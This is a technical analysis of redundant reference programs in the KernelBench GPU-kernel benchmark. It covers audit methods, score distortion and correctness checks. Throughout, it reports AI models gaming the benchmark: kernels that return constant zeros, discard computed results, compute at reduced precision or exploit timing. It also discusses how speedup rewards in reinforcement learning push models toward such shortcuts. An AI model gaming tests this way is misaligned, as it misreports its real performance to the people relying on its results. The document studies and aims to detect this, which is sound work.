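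| Flagged by | Level 1 | Level 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filters only | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Language model only | 10 | 52 | 62 |
| Both | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 19 | 69 | 88 |

The language model found many simplifications that don't show up in the output statistics. For example, it found the diagonal matrix in Level 1 problem 12, the reorderable sums in Level 2 problems 14, 18 and 42, and the redundant LeakyReLU in Level 2 problem 7.

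But it also flagged 63 of the 100 Level 2 problems, which is too many to be useful. One of them is problem 76, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and ReLU. This is a very common kind of network layer, and every step affects the result. The model may have flagged it because a program could merge the addition with the multiplication's bias, or because a fused kernel would be faster. However, Level 2 is meant to test fusion, so a criterion that counts unfused operations as inefficient would flag nearly every chain of operations.

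The language model missed problems 23 and 80, in which all the work is removable, but the output filters found both. In the table, the language model flagged problem 83 and the output filters did not. This doesn't fit the derivation, because an output that is always zero lies within ±0.01 and doesn't vary, whatever the weights and dropout, so the filters should have flagged it. Either the entry is a mistake or the team ran a different version of the program. For problem 23, the seed filters flagged the program but the range filter did not, which a nonzero shift in its GroupNorm would explain.

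Newer models would probably miss less. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for kernels, it recognised the constant output in all three problems. But when they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 look for illegitimate shortcuts in 453 fast kernels, at least one model flagged 48 kernels and both flagged only 6. A manual review cleared 2 of those 6. Reference programs may be easier to assess than kernels, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a single model's judgement.

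A yes-or-no answer also gives the auditor little to check. It is more useful to ask the model which step can be removed and have it write the shorter program in PyTorch. The auditor can then run both programs on the same inputs and measure how much work the simplification saves.

### Comparing the work done with the work needed

A natural way to measure the saving is to divide the number of operations in the reference program by the number in its simplified form. For problem 18, at the layer sizes in the earlier worked example, the ratio is about 1,600. For problem 76 it is close to 1. The ratio also covers simplifications whose result still depends on the input, which a test for constant outputs misses. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, it separates large savings from trivial ones, such as dropping the LeakyReLU in problem 7. But someone first has to find the simplified form, and no general procedure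 finds the shortest program equivalent to a given one.

Counting the operations is easier, although common tools miss some. In *SOLAR*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested two PyTorch operation counters, fvcore and ptflops. Both returned a count for all 100 Level 2 problems. On Level 1, fvcore returned zero for 40 problems and ptflops for 37, because neither counts operations such as ReLU that act on each number separately. Neither reports how much data a program moves. Asking a language model directly for the theoretical minimum running time worked on all Level 2 problems and 96% of Level 1, but on only 38% of Level 3, where the model failed to track the dimensions correctly.

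SOLAR, the tool that Huang and colleagues built at the chip maker NVIDIA, covers all of KernelBench. A language model first translates the PyTorch program into simple loops, and SOLAR checks the translation by comparing its output with the original's. A conventional program then works out the number of operations and the amount of data from the dimensions of the loops. The minimum running time on a given GPU follows from its peak speeds:

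minimum time = max( operations ÷ operations per second, bytes ÷ bytes per second )

The formula takes the larger of the two times because a GPU can compute and move data simultaneously. Huang and colleagues also used SOLAR to search for a more efficient order of the linear steps in an attention design by DeepSeek, and found one that reduces the arithmetic by a factor of 2.04. The same kind of search should find the simplification in problem 18.

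SOLAR would not find the constant-output problems. It derives its counts from tensor dimensions, not values, so it can't detect that m − mean(m) is zero, and it would count the whole matrix multiplication in problem 80 as necessary. Its check of the translation is also weak for such problems, because any translation that returns zeros would pass.

A minimum time that includes unnecessary work can still help an auditor, because a simplified kernel may run faster than that. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing every kernel's running time with the hardware limit. In its example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100 takes about 137 billion operations. At 990 trillion operations per second, the GPU needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes only 0.029 milliseconds, so the limit is 0.138 milliseconds, and the lab concludes that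 any faster kernel must have something wrong with it.

At the sizes in the worked example, problem 18 also takes about 137 billion operations, so its apparent limit is the same. But a kernel that sums the weights first only has to read about 151 megabytes of 16-bit numbers. At the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes 0.045 milliseconds, about a third of the apparent limit. A kernel that beats the apparent limit may therefore be correct. Its speed shows only that it skipped some of the reference program's work, so the auditor still has to find out whether that work was necessary.

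Computer algebra could settle some of these cases. *Racer* (2026) describes a kernel bug finder that writes the outputs of two programs as formulas and tries to simplify their difference to zero. An output tensor can have thousands of entries, so the tool reuses a proof wherever two entries have the same formula with different input variables. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) also uses formulas and checks one output location for all inputs instead of all locations for one input.

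Both methods compare a kernel with its reference program, but an auditor could adapt them by entering the reference program twice with different input variable names. If the difference between the two outputs simplifies to zero, the output does not depend on the input. In exact arithmetic this would be a proof, which no number of test runs can provide. This check would not flag problem 18, whose output does depend on the input. It can also be inconclusive, which *Racer* lists among the main difficulties of the approach.

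### Letting a model try the problems

The most expensive method is to have a capable model optimize every problem and then examine how it got its speedups. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) did this while building a benchmark at NVIDIA. Experts and a language model had already reviewed the candidate problems, and automated runs had checked the reference programs for numerical correctness. An AI agent then tried to optimize each problem. On some, it reached high speedups by exploiting ambiguities in the problem definition instead of writing a faster kernel. Lin and colleagues dropped the problems that failed any of these checks, leaving 245.

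Such a trial can uncover redundancies that nobody thought to test for, but only if the model finds them. *KForge* (2025), which describes a system that writes kernels for several types of chip, reports constant outputs in 1% of the Level 1 and Level 2 problems. That is two problems, although KernelBench has at least three whose output is always zero. However, one of the models reduced a matrix-matrix multiplication to a matrix-vector multiplication, which output statistics would not reveal. A comment in the model's code described the simplification, so the comments in unusually fast kernels are a good place to look for redundancies.

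### Choosing and combining the methods

The table compares the methods by how many problems they flagged in KernelBench and which kinds of removable work they can find.

| Method | Flagged | Constant outputs | Input-dependent simplifications | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's output filters | 45 of 250 (43 according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab) | Most | Only by accident | Large averages, loss functions |
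| Output filters of Lange and colleagues | 26 of 200 | Most, but not problem 83 | Only by accident, as with problem 44 | Softmax, loss functions |
| Twelve runs with transformed inputs (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 of 250 | All known cases | None | Possible, as with relu(x − 4) |
| Language model reading the code (Lange and colleagues) | 74 of 200 | Some, but not problems 23 and 80 | Many | Ordinary chains such as problem 76 |
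| Operation counts | – | Yes, given a simplified program | Yes, given a simplified program | Few, if both programs agree |
| Kernels written by models (*KForge*) | 2 of 200 with constant output | Those the model notices | Those the model notices | Kernels that exploit other loopholes |

The benchmark also changed between the audits. Lange and colleagues examined the original version, and the developers later fixed a program with a softmax after a global mean, which is presumably why problem 13 is not among the three that Zhang and colleagues excluded.

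In practice, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Record the exact version of the benchmark, since problem numbers and programs change.
2. Run each reference program with several input seeds and fixed weights. Flag it if its outputs lie within the benchmark's error margin or vary by less than that margin.
3. Rerun the flagged programs with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and derive the identity for any that remain constant.
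4. Ask at least two language models to name the removable steps in every program, including those that passed, and to write a shorter version. Ignore suggestions that only fuse operations.
5. Run each shorter version against the original on varied inputs, and compare the operation counts.
6. Have a strong model optimize all the problems, and read every kernel that is faster than the hardware limit or far faster than the others.
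7. Note the reason for each flag, because a constant output, a wasteful formula and an output that is too small to test call for different repairs.

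## What models did with these problems and how it changed reported scores

In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1's fastest kernels for problem 23 apparently still computed a convolution whose result is always zero. Later systems found shortcuts for this problem and similar ones. Some of the largest speedups in published KernelBench results come from reference programs with redundant operations. The table lists the main documented cases, with speedups over PyTorch in eager mode.

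| System | Problem | Speedup | What the kernel does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's gallery (2025) | Level 2, 23 | 128.5 | Finishes in 0.01 milliseconds |
| CUDA-L1 (July 2025) | Level 2, 83 | 120.3 | Probably returns zeros |
| CUDA-L1 | Level 1, 12 | 64.4 | Scales the rows with one line of PyTorch |
| Search by Lange and colleagues (September 2025) | Level 2, 13 | 123.6 | Writes the constant s × tanh(1) |
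| Search by Lange and colleagues | Level 1, 12 | 51.2 | Scales the rows with custom GPU code |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | Level 2, 23 | 71 | Returns zeros |
| GPT-5.5 | Level 2, 80 | 34 | Returns zeros |
| GPT-5.5 | Level 2, 83 | 235 | Returns zeros |

### How the systems found the shortcuts

Li and colleagues trained CUDA-L1 from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, in three stages. The model first learned to imitate working kernels from six models, including DeepSeek-V3, and then trained on its own working kernels. The last stage was reinforcement learning with speedup as the reward, which made the model more likely to write kernels with high speedups. Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same 250 KernelBench problems, so the model could learn a separate trick for each one. They also checked each kernel on 1,000 random inputs instead of five, which catches more wrong kernels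 but doesn't exclude valid simplifications, because their outputs are correct.

CUDA-L1's mean speedup over all problems was 3.12× on an NVIDIA A100. The paper's abstract still gives 17.7×, an older figure that apparently includes kernels that exploited the timing method.

In *CudaForge*, Zhang and colleagues report that nine of the ten released CUDA-L1 kernels with the largest speedups contain no custom code in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, and rely on standard PyTorch operations. In problem 12, for example, the model replaced `torch.diag(A) @ B` with the broadcast product `B * A.unsqueeze(1)`, and this change alone gave the 64.4x speedup.

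The code that Zhang and colleagues print for problem 83 doesn't explain the reported speedup of 120.3. It runs the convolution, normalization, minimum, clamp and dropout in the same order as the reference program, so it should take about as long. It also stores the convolution's stride, padding and dilation, with a comment about calculating the output shape, but never uses them. A program that only returns zeros would need these settings to calculate the size of its output. The kernel on kernelbench-evo's page *2.83. 3D Convolution with Group Normalization and Post-Processing* does a similar calculation before filling the output. CUDA-L1's fast kernel therefore probably returned zeros too, and the printed code may be a mixture of two versions.

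Lange and colleagues used search instead of training. In each round, four models (OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) together propose eight kernels. Language models then pick the four that seem most likely to be correct, and the system times these on H100 GPUs. The prompts for the next round include up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, so a shortcut one model finds becomes an example for the others. The search costs about $5 per kernel in model fees.

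On problem 12, it produced an elaborate CUDA kernel in which each thread scales four numbers. The kernel's speedup was 51.2x, lower than what CUDA-L1 achieved with a single line of PyTorch. The two ran on different GPUs, so the speedups are not strictly comparable, but nearly all of the gain must come from no longer multiplying by zeros rather than from the custom code.

The search's kernel for problem 13 still contains loops that compute the whole convolution, but it discards the result. Loops this simple are very unlikely to run 124 times as fast as PyTorch's tuned convolution. NVIDIA's compiler, like most compilers, deletes calculations whose results the program never uses, so the GPU probably never runs the loops. A reader who skims the source code could mistake the kernel for an extremely fast convolution.

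For problem 23, the fastest kernel in Sakana AI's gallery takes 0.01 milliseconds. The reference program on Sakana AI's page for this problem adds 0.02 to the shift in GroupNorm, so the output is always 0.02 instead of 0. This would explain why Lange and colleagues' range filter missed the problem.

GPT-5.5 found the shortcuts without a search or any feedback on its kernels. For *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang and colleagues gave it the standard prompt five times per problem and kept the fastest correct kernel. Its speedups on the three problems with constant output differ widely, but dividing each reference program's running time by the speedup shows that the kernels themselves take similar times:

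| Problem | Reference program | Speedup | Kernel (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1.54 ms | 71 | 0.022 ms |
| 80 | 0.386 ms | 34 | 0.011 ms |
| 83 | 4.27 ms | 235 | 0.018 ms |

The kernels' times differ by a factor of two, and most of each is probably the fixed time it takes to start a kernel. The reference programs' times differ by a factor of 11. The speedup is higher for problem 83 (235) than for problem 80 (34) because PyTorch spends more time on unnecessary work in problem 83, not because the kernel is better.

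### What a few large speedups do to an average

The papers report averages over their whole problem sets. The adjusted figures below are calculated from those published numbers, except where a team published its own.

For CUDA-L1, the mean speedup on the 100 Level 2 problems is 3.55, so the speedups add up to 355. Problem 83 contributes 120 of this, or 1.2 to the mean. Without it, the mean is

(355 − 120) ÷ 99 ≈ 2.4

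The median, which is the speedup of the middle problem, is only 1.39 and would hardly change.

There must be other large results, since 2.4 is still far above the median. A quarter of the Level 2 speedups are at or below 1.20, half are at or below 1.39, and three quarters are at or below 2.05. The lowest 75 speedups therefore add up to at most

25 × (1.20 + 1.39 + 2.05) = 116

which leaves at least 239 for the top 25. After subtracting the 120, the other 24 still average about 5 or more. Some of these may be good kernels for ordinary programs, so a high average alone doesn't show how much of it comes from redundancy.

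A single result can also distort a comparison between GPUs. Li and colleagues ran the kernels from the A100 on four other GPUs and reported these results for all 250 problems:

| GPU | Mean | Largest speedup | Mean without the largest (calculated) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.85 | 368 | 2.39 | 1.32 |
| L40 | 3.13 | 182 | 2.41 | 1.31 |
| A100 | 3.12 | 120 | 2.65 | 1.42 |
| RTX 3090 | 2.51 | 114 | 2.06 | 1.18 |
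| H20 | 2.38 | 63.7 | 2.13 | 1.34 |

The paper calls the H100's performance exceptional and suggests that the optimizations are especially compatible with it. But one problem contributes nearly 1.5 of the H100's mean speedup of 3.85. Without the largest speedup on each GPU, the A100 moves from third to first by mean, and it is also first by median. That ranking is less surprising, because the model was trained on an A100. The largest speedup may not come from problem 83 on every GPU, but its effect on the mean doesn't depend on which problem produced it.

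Lange and colleagues calculated the effect of exclusions themselves. Their average over the 200 problems in Levels 1 and 2 is 3.13, and it falls to 1.49 without the 88 problems they flagged. If these are ordinary means over all the problems, the flagged ones averaged

(200 × 3.13 − 112 × 1.49) ÷ 88 ≈ 5.2

Problem 12 in Level 1 and problem 13 in Level 2 affect the average most. Removing only these two would lower it to about 2.3, which accounts for half of the total drop.

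Redundancy can't explain the whole drop, though. The 88 excluded problems include ordinary chains of operations, such as problem 76, and programs such as softmax whose outputs are too small to test. The exclusions also reduce Level 2's share from half of the original 200 problems to 31 of the remaining 112. The other 81 are single operations, which leave less room for speedups, so the average would probably fall even if none of the excluded programs were redundant.

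In *CudaForge*, Zhang and colleagues report a mean speedup of 1.78 on Levels 1 and 2, and present this as an advantage over the 1.49 of Lange and colleagues. But the 1.78 covers all 200 problems, while the 1.49 covers only those left after the exclusions. On the full set, Lange and colleagues' system averages 3.13, which puts it ahead of CudaForge. This comparison is also imperfect, because one team used an RTX 6000 and the other an H100.

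In *CudaForge*, Zhang and colleagues let their system revise each kernel for up to 30 rounds instead of 10 on a sample of 25 problems. The mean speedup rose from 1.77 to 2.27, while the median stayed at 1.32. The sum of the 25 speedups therefore rose by about 12.5, and one or two problems could account for all of that gain. One candidate is Level 2 problem 13, which is in the sample and had a constant output in the original benchmark.

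### How sensitive each measure is

The geometric mean reduces the effect of outliers because it averages logarithms. METR uses it as its main measure, and so do Zhang and colleagues in *KernelBench-Verified*. After leaving out problems 23, 80 and 83, they report a geometric mean of 0.85 for GPT-5.5 on Level 2. It solved 96 of the remaining 97 problems correctly, so the natural logarithms of its speedups add up to

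96 × ln 0.85 = 96 × (−0.1625) = −15.60

The three excluded speedups would add

ln 71 + ln 34 + ln 235 = 4.26 + 3.53 + 5.46 = 13.25

With all 99 correct problems, the geometric mean would be

exp( (−15.60 + 13.25) ÷ 99 ) = exp(−0.0237) ≈ 0.98

Filling the output with zeros on three problems would thus have taken a model from clearly slower than PyTorch on average to nearly as fast. It could also change the gap between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in second place, has a geometric mean of 0.73. If it had only matched PyTorch on the three problems, its score would have been 0.74, and GPT-5.5's lead would have doubled from 0.12 to 0.24.

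An arithmetic mean would have changed far more. The three speedups alone contribute

(71 + 34 + 235) ÷ 99 ≈ 3.4

Zhang and colleagues don't use an arithmetic mean, but with the three problems included it would be at least 4.3, because an arithmetic mean is never lower than the geometric mean of the same numbers.

| Measure for GPT-5.5 on Level 2 | Without problems 23, 80 and 83 | With them (calculated) |
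|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | At least 0.85 | At least 4.3 |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Median | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| fast_1 | 64.9% | 66.0% |
| fast_10 | About 3% | About 6% |

The median and fast_1 barely change because they don't depend on the size of an outlier, but fast_p is not robust to outliers when p is large. The 3% for fast_10 is based on the assumption that GPT-5.5 exceeded a speedup of 10 only on problems 18, 42 and 44, which allow input-dependent simplifications. If so, every Level 2 problem that counts towards fast_10 has a redundant reference program.

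Those three problems also affect the published 0.85, because Zhang and colleagues kept them in the benchmark. They report speedups above 10 there for the top model or models. If GPT-5.5 exceeded 10 on all three, leaving them out would lower its geometric mean to at most

exp( (−15.60 − 3 × ln 10) ÷ 93 ) ≈ 0.79

So excluding only the constant-output problems does not remove the whole effect.

Very slow kernels can also pull the geometric mean down. GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch on 63 of the 97 problems, so its median speedup is above 1, but its geometric mean is 0.85 because of kernels like the one for problem 94, which had a speedup of 0.21. The typical Level 2 kernel from Zhang and colleagues' best model was therefore faster than PyTorch, although they describe slightly slower kernels as the typical outcome. Readers need the median or fast_1 alongside the geometric mean to notice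 this.

### Whether a compiled baseline removes the advantage

All the speedups so far are measured against reference programs run in eager mode. Compiling the reference programs with torch.compile might solve the problem if the compiler recognised the redundant operations. For problem 83, which always returns zeros, the reference program would then be about as fast as a kernel that fills the output with zeros, and the speedup would be close to 1.

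Measurements by Li and colleagues show that this doesn't happen. With torch.compile, CUDA-L1's largest Level 2 speedup on the A100 falls from 120 to 69. It is 80 in a compiler mode meant to reduce overhead and 98 with CUDA Graphs, which start a recorded sequence of kernels all at once. If the 120 and the 69 both come from problem 83, compiling made the reference program about 1.7 times as fast. Similarly, the speedup of Sakana AI's fastest kernel for problem 23 drops from 128.5 to 82.3, a factor of 1.6. One would expect gains of this size if the compiler fuses the steps after the convolution but still computes the convolution.

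Compiling the reference program can have a larger effect. On the H100, CUDA-L1's largest speedup over all levels drops from 368 against the reference in eager mode to 49.7 against the reference with torch.compile. On the problem where the speedup was 368, the compiled reference must therefore have been at least seven times as fast as in eager mode. Even a speedup of 50 is still far above those of the other kernels.

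The average becomes only slightly less distorted. CUDA-L1's Level 2 mean falls from 3.55 to 2.91, and the largest result still accounts for 0.69 of the 2.91. The median rises from 1.39 to 1.55, probably because the compiler's overhead slows some small programs. A geometric mean would change even less. Dividing each of GPT-5.5's three speedups by 1.7, with everything else the same, would lower its score from 0.98 to 0.96 when the constant-output problems are included.

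Zhang and colleagues had other reasons for keeping eager mode in *KernelBench-Verified*. They wanted to correct the standard test without replacing it, and torch.compile fails on some Level 3 patterns. They also expect models to score lower against a compiled baseline on Levels 2 and 3, where torch.compile can fuse operations. A compiled baseline is therefore a stricter test of fusion, but it does not replace an audit for redundant programs.

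### Outliers as a training signal

When speedup is the reward for reinforcement learning, a redundant problem can influence what the model learns as well as its score. CUDA-L1 uses a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several kernels for the same problem and the training program compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the model more likely to write kernels with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train another kernel-writing model. Their reward formula gives a correct kernel 0.3 plus its speedup, with no upper limit, and an incorrect kernel 0. They trained on 180 of the 200 problems in Levels 1 and 2, so at least 68 of the 88 problems that Lange and colleagues flagged must have been in the training set.

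Consider a group of 16 correct kernels for a problem with constant output. Fourteen run as fast as PyTorch, one is twice as fast because of good fusion, and one returns the constant, for a speedup of 120. The mean speedup is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 28.8. The kernel with the constant gets an advantage of

(120 − 8.5) ÷ 28.8 ≈ 3.87

and the one that is twice as fast gets

(2 − 8.5) ÷ 28.8 ≈ −0.23

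Training therefore makes the well-fused kernel less likely, almost as much as it does the 14 kernels that gained no speed, whose advantage is −0.26. If the kernel with the constant had run only as fast as PyTorch, the well-fused one would have had the advantage of 3.87. The outlier makes the advantages of good and mediocre kernels nearly equal, and the model learns mainly to look for ways to avoid the computation.

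However, the normalization also limits the damage. Because it is done separately for each problem, a speedup of 120 on one problem does not make the rewards on the others negligible, as it would if the training program added up all the speedups. In this example, an outlier of 12 or 1,200 would also get nearly the same advantage as one of 120. The largest advantage a single kernel can get in a group of 16 is √15, or about 3.87.

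In Kevin's training, the model revises its kernel over four turns. Each turn's reward is its own score plus 0.4 times the next turn's score, 0.4² times the one after that, and so on. This is meant to reward a flawed attempt that leads to a good kernel. But if the next turn returns a constant and scores 120.3, an incorrect kernel gets 0.4 × 120.3, or about 48, which is far more than a correct and well-fused kernel could score on its own.

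Li and colleagues added a limit on sudden jumps in the reward. They subtract the mean μ of the reward distribution, divide by its standard deviation σ, and cut off the result at −k and k:

smoothed reward = clip( (reward − μ) ÷ σ, −k, k )

They set k to 1.5 because they considered a speedup of 1.5 over PyTorch already significant. But k counts standard deviations, so the two numbers have different units. With μ = 1.5 and σ = 1, for instance, the limit is a speedup of 3.

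How much clipping helps depends on which values μ and σ are computed from. Li and colleagues describe group normalization as a further step, and if it comes after clipping, it can undo much of clipping's effect. The table shows the final advantages for the group of 16 kernels above.

| Speedup | No clipping | μ and σ from the same group | μ = 1.5 and σ = 1, from many problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 kernels) | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.36 |
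| 2 | −0.23 | −0.18 | +1.54 |
| 120 | +3.87 | +3.87 | +3.44 |

If μ and σ come from the same group, the outlier inflates σ, so clipping changes almost nothing after the second normalization. If they come from a wider set of ordinary results, the clipping limit is low enough to preserve the difference between a speedup of 1 and one of 2, and the well-fused kernel gets a positive advantage. The constant still scores highest, but it no longer makes the model unlearn good fusion.

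CUDA-L1 also learns from its prompts, which contain earlier kernels for the same problem and their speedups. High-scoring kernels are more likely to be included, and the model is instructed to analyse why some kernels are faster than others. Once one attempt has returned zeros, it is likely to appear as an example in later prompts. Clipping the reward for the training update does not by itself prevent this.

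The system's other safeguards are meant to catch cheating and measurement errors. If the reward jumps, a second model, DeepSeek-R1 according to Li and colleagues, checks whether the code exploits the reward system by comparing it with the three most similar known exploits. The team also remeasures any speedup above 3 on another GPU of the same type and accepts it only if the results differ by less than 10%. A kernel that returns zeros for problem 83 would pass the second measurement because it really is that fast. To exclude it, the checking model would have to flag a kernel whose output is correct for every input, and the speedup of 120 in the final results suggests that it did not.

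## Checking that a simplified kernel still computes the same function

A kernel that returns zeros for problem 83 passes any number of random tests because zero is the right answer. But a wrong simplification can pass them too, if it relies on a condition that the test inputs always happen to meet. A reviewer can look for such conditions in four steps:

1. Write the identity as an equation, with the reference program's formula on one side and the kernel's on the other.
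2. Go through the derivation and note what each step assumes about the layers' settings, their parameters and the values they receive.
3. Look up each assumption in the problem file, and construct a small case that violates it.
4. Test the kernel on such cases, or prove the equation.

The third step often takes only a few numbers.

### Layer parameters and settings

Zhang and colleagues state in *KernelBench-Verified* that problem 23 returns zero "regardless of input data or weights". Their derivation covers the normalized values, which sum to zero in every group, but omits the scale and shift that GroupNorm then applies to each channel. A network learns both in training.

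Take a group of two channels with one value each, 1 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalized values are −1 and 1. If the scales are 1 and 2 and the shifts are 0, the mean of the output is

(1 × (−1) + 2 × 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5

If the two inputs swap places, the mean is −0.5, so the output depends on the input. The statement therefore holds for the convolution's weights but not for GroupNorm's. The output is constant only if all channels in a group have the same scale, in which case it equals the average of the shifts.

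A kernel that returns zeros is valid with KernelBench's default scales and shifts, but it would be wrong in a trained network. Testing with more seeds doesn't reveal this, because PyTorch starts every GroupNorm with the same scales and shifts whatever the seed. A tester has to give both programs the same set of unequal scales.

The shortcut for transposed convolutions depends on a layer setting instead. With the input (1, 2) and the filter (1, 1, 1), the full output is

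(1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2, 2) = (1, 3, 3, 2)

Its sum is 9, and the shortcut gives the same result, (1 + 2) × (1 + 1 + 1) = 9. If the layer's padding crops one element at each end, only (3, 3) remains, and the sum is 6. The shortcut still gives 9 unless the kernel subtracts the two cropped products.

This affects problem 44, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a genuine simplification to the sum of the filter times the sum of the input. The original program, shown on Sakana AI's page, uses 32 × 32 pixel images, 3 × 3 filters, a stride of 2, and padding and output padding of 1. The padding crops a row or column at every edge, and the output padding restores those at the bottom and right. The simplification is not exact because the output still lacks the first row and column, which contain 191 of the 9,216 products for each pair of channels, or about 2%.

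The mistake is hard to see in a test. If every product were equal and the true mean were 0.2, the shortcut would return about 0.204, which KernelBench's original margin of 0.01 accepts. On images of 128 × 128 pixels, it would return 0.201, which passes even with the margin of 0.001 in *KernelBench-Verified*. Yet the exact correction is cheap. For each pair of channels, the kernel subtracts the products that fall in the missing row and column:

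(first input row) × (first filter row) + (first input column) × (first filter column) − (corner input) × (corner filter entry)

Here each row or column stands for the sum of its values. The last term is there because the first two both include the corner.

### Infinities, random steps and small constants

In algebra, x − x is always 0. Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which also include infinity, for results too large to represent, and NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results such as ∞ − ∞. According to the GNU manual, if x is infinite or NaN, then x − x is not 0, x ÷ x is not 1 and x × 0 is not 0.

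In problem 80, an infinite maximum therefore makes the reference program return NaN, while the simplified kernel returns 0. The diagonal matrix in Level 1 problem 12 is affected too. Let A be (2, 3) and let the rows of B be (∞, 4) and (5, 6). In the reference program, the first entry of the second row is

0 × ∞ + 3 × 5 = NaN

A kernel that only scales the rows returns 15. That is arguably the better answer, but it is a different one.

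Such differences are common in generated kernels. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) scattered NaNs and infinities through the inputs of 2,638 kernels that another project's pipeline had accepted. About a third of the kernels (868) did not reproduce the reference program's pattern of NaNs and infinities, most often because they replaced them with ordinary numbers. Shah and Shrestha count this as an error because the kernels are supposed to be drop-in replacements, and a NaN can be the only sign that a training run has failed. They concede that the kernels may never have been meant to support such inputs. KernelBench draws only finite inputs, so for its problems it is reasonable to accept the simplification and state "for finite values" as a condition.

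Whether dropout can be deleted without changing the function depends on the mode in which the program runs. In training mode with a rate of one half, dropout turns a 3 into either 0 or 6, so deleting it preserves the average but changes every output. The reference program's outputs also vary from run to run in this mode, so a comparison makes sense only in evaluation mode or if both programs use the same random numbers.

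In problems 33 and 39, the scale s before BatchNorm cancels only if the variance is much larger than the small constant ε. Suppose s is 10, ε is 0.00001, and a value lies 0.001 above a mean with variance 0.000001. The reference program computes

10 × 0.001 ÷ √(100 × 0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.95

and a kernel that ignores the scale computes

0.001 ÷ √(0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.30

With a variance of 1, the two would differ by only 0.0005%. A kernel can avoid the problem by replacing ε with ε ÷ s², which makes the identity exact for any positive s. To catch kernels that don't, *AutoKernel* (2026), a system that optimizes kernels by repeated trials, tests normalizations on inputs with almost no variance. Multiplying the inputs by 0.01, as Zhang and colleagues do, has a similar effect because it divides the variance by 10,000.

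### Rounding error and tolerance

Some simplifications give exactly the same floating-point result as the reference program, while others change the rounding. The table lists the main simplifications and their conditions, assuming all values are finite.

| Simplification | Further condition | Same result in floating point? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 12: scale the rows | None | Yes, at equal precision |
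| Problem 13: softmax of one number is 1 | Only one channel remains | Yes |
| Problem 18: sum the weights first | No nonlinear step before the sum | No |
| Problem 23: mean after GroupNorm is 0 | Equal scales within each group, shifts that average 0 | No, the reference may return a tiny number |
| Problem 44: input sums × filter sums | Correction for cropped edges | No |
| Problem 80: m − m = 0 | The maximum leaves one number per sample | Yes |
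| Problem 83: minimum, then clamp | None | Yes |
| Problems 33 and 39: drop the scale before BatchNorm | Positive scale, variance much larger than ε | No |

Where rounding differs, a test needs a tolerance that depends on how many numbers the program adds. Zhang and colleagues estimate the error of a sum of N numbers as ε√N, where ε is the relative spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers, about 0.00000012. For a million numbers this gives 0.00012. They expect up to 0.0006 when several such steps follow one another, so they set a single tolerance of 0.001 for all problems. Shah and Shrestha instead set a tolerance for each operation, 4ε√N times the typical size of the values.

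A stricter tolerance isn't always better. When Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 0.0001, the share of Level 1 problems that GPT-5.5 solved correctly fell from 99% to 83%, and its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. They attribute both changes to large reductions, whose normal rounding error approaches 0.0001 and on which the kernels tend to be slow. The stricter test removed these kernels from the average.

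But a loose tolerance accepts kernels that do less work than required. *RESOLVE* (2026), which combines testing with proof, found two optimized kernels for KernelBench Level 1 that don't access memory at all and still pass the benchmark's tests. A correct kernel for a constant-output problem may ignore its input, but it still has to write the constant. Kernels can also pass by computing at low precision. In the agent trial for SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues found 259 kernels, 6.4% of all submissions, that computed at lower precision than required and converted the result back.

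In an operator chain, later steps can hide an earlier mistake. *MKEvolve* (2026), a system in which several models write a kernel in parts, therefore checks each operation separately, with its own tolerance. A simplified kernel produces no intermediate results for the steps it skips, so those steps can't be checked this way.

For linear steps, a tester can avoid rounding by using small whole numbers as inputs and weights. The 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If no partial sum exceeds that, both orders of addition give the same sum, and the mistake in the transposed convolution shows up as 9 instead of 6. For other programs, computing the reference at 64-bit precision helps, as *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) does. A kernel that adds fewer numbers can be more accurate than the 32-bit reference program, and comparing the two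 would attribute the reference's error to the kernel.

### Two model judges and 453 fast kernels

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judge 453 fast kernels, all of which had passed the tests on four kinds of input. The judges saw the reference program, the kernel, and the kernel's measured speedup and memory use. The instructions told them to accept algebraic simplifications as long as the output is mathematically equivalent. But the first question on their checklist was "Whether every operation in the reference is performed in the kernel", and a valid simplification fails that check.

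| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 6 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

The two kernels that Zhang and colleagues cleared in their manual review have loops for exactly 64 channels or 128 features, which is legitimate because the problems fix these sizes. They classified the other four as genuine hacks:

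| Problem | Written by | Speedup | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, 100: hinge loss | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3 | Matches the targets to rows instead of columns |
| Level 1, 90: cumulative product | GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | Stops once the product is zero |
| Level 3, 47: NetVLAD | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | Replaces a computed length by √32 |
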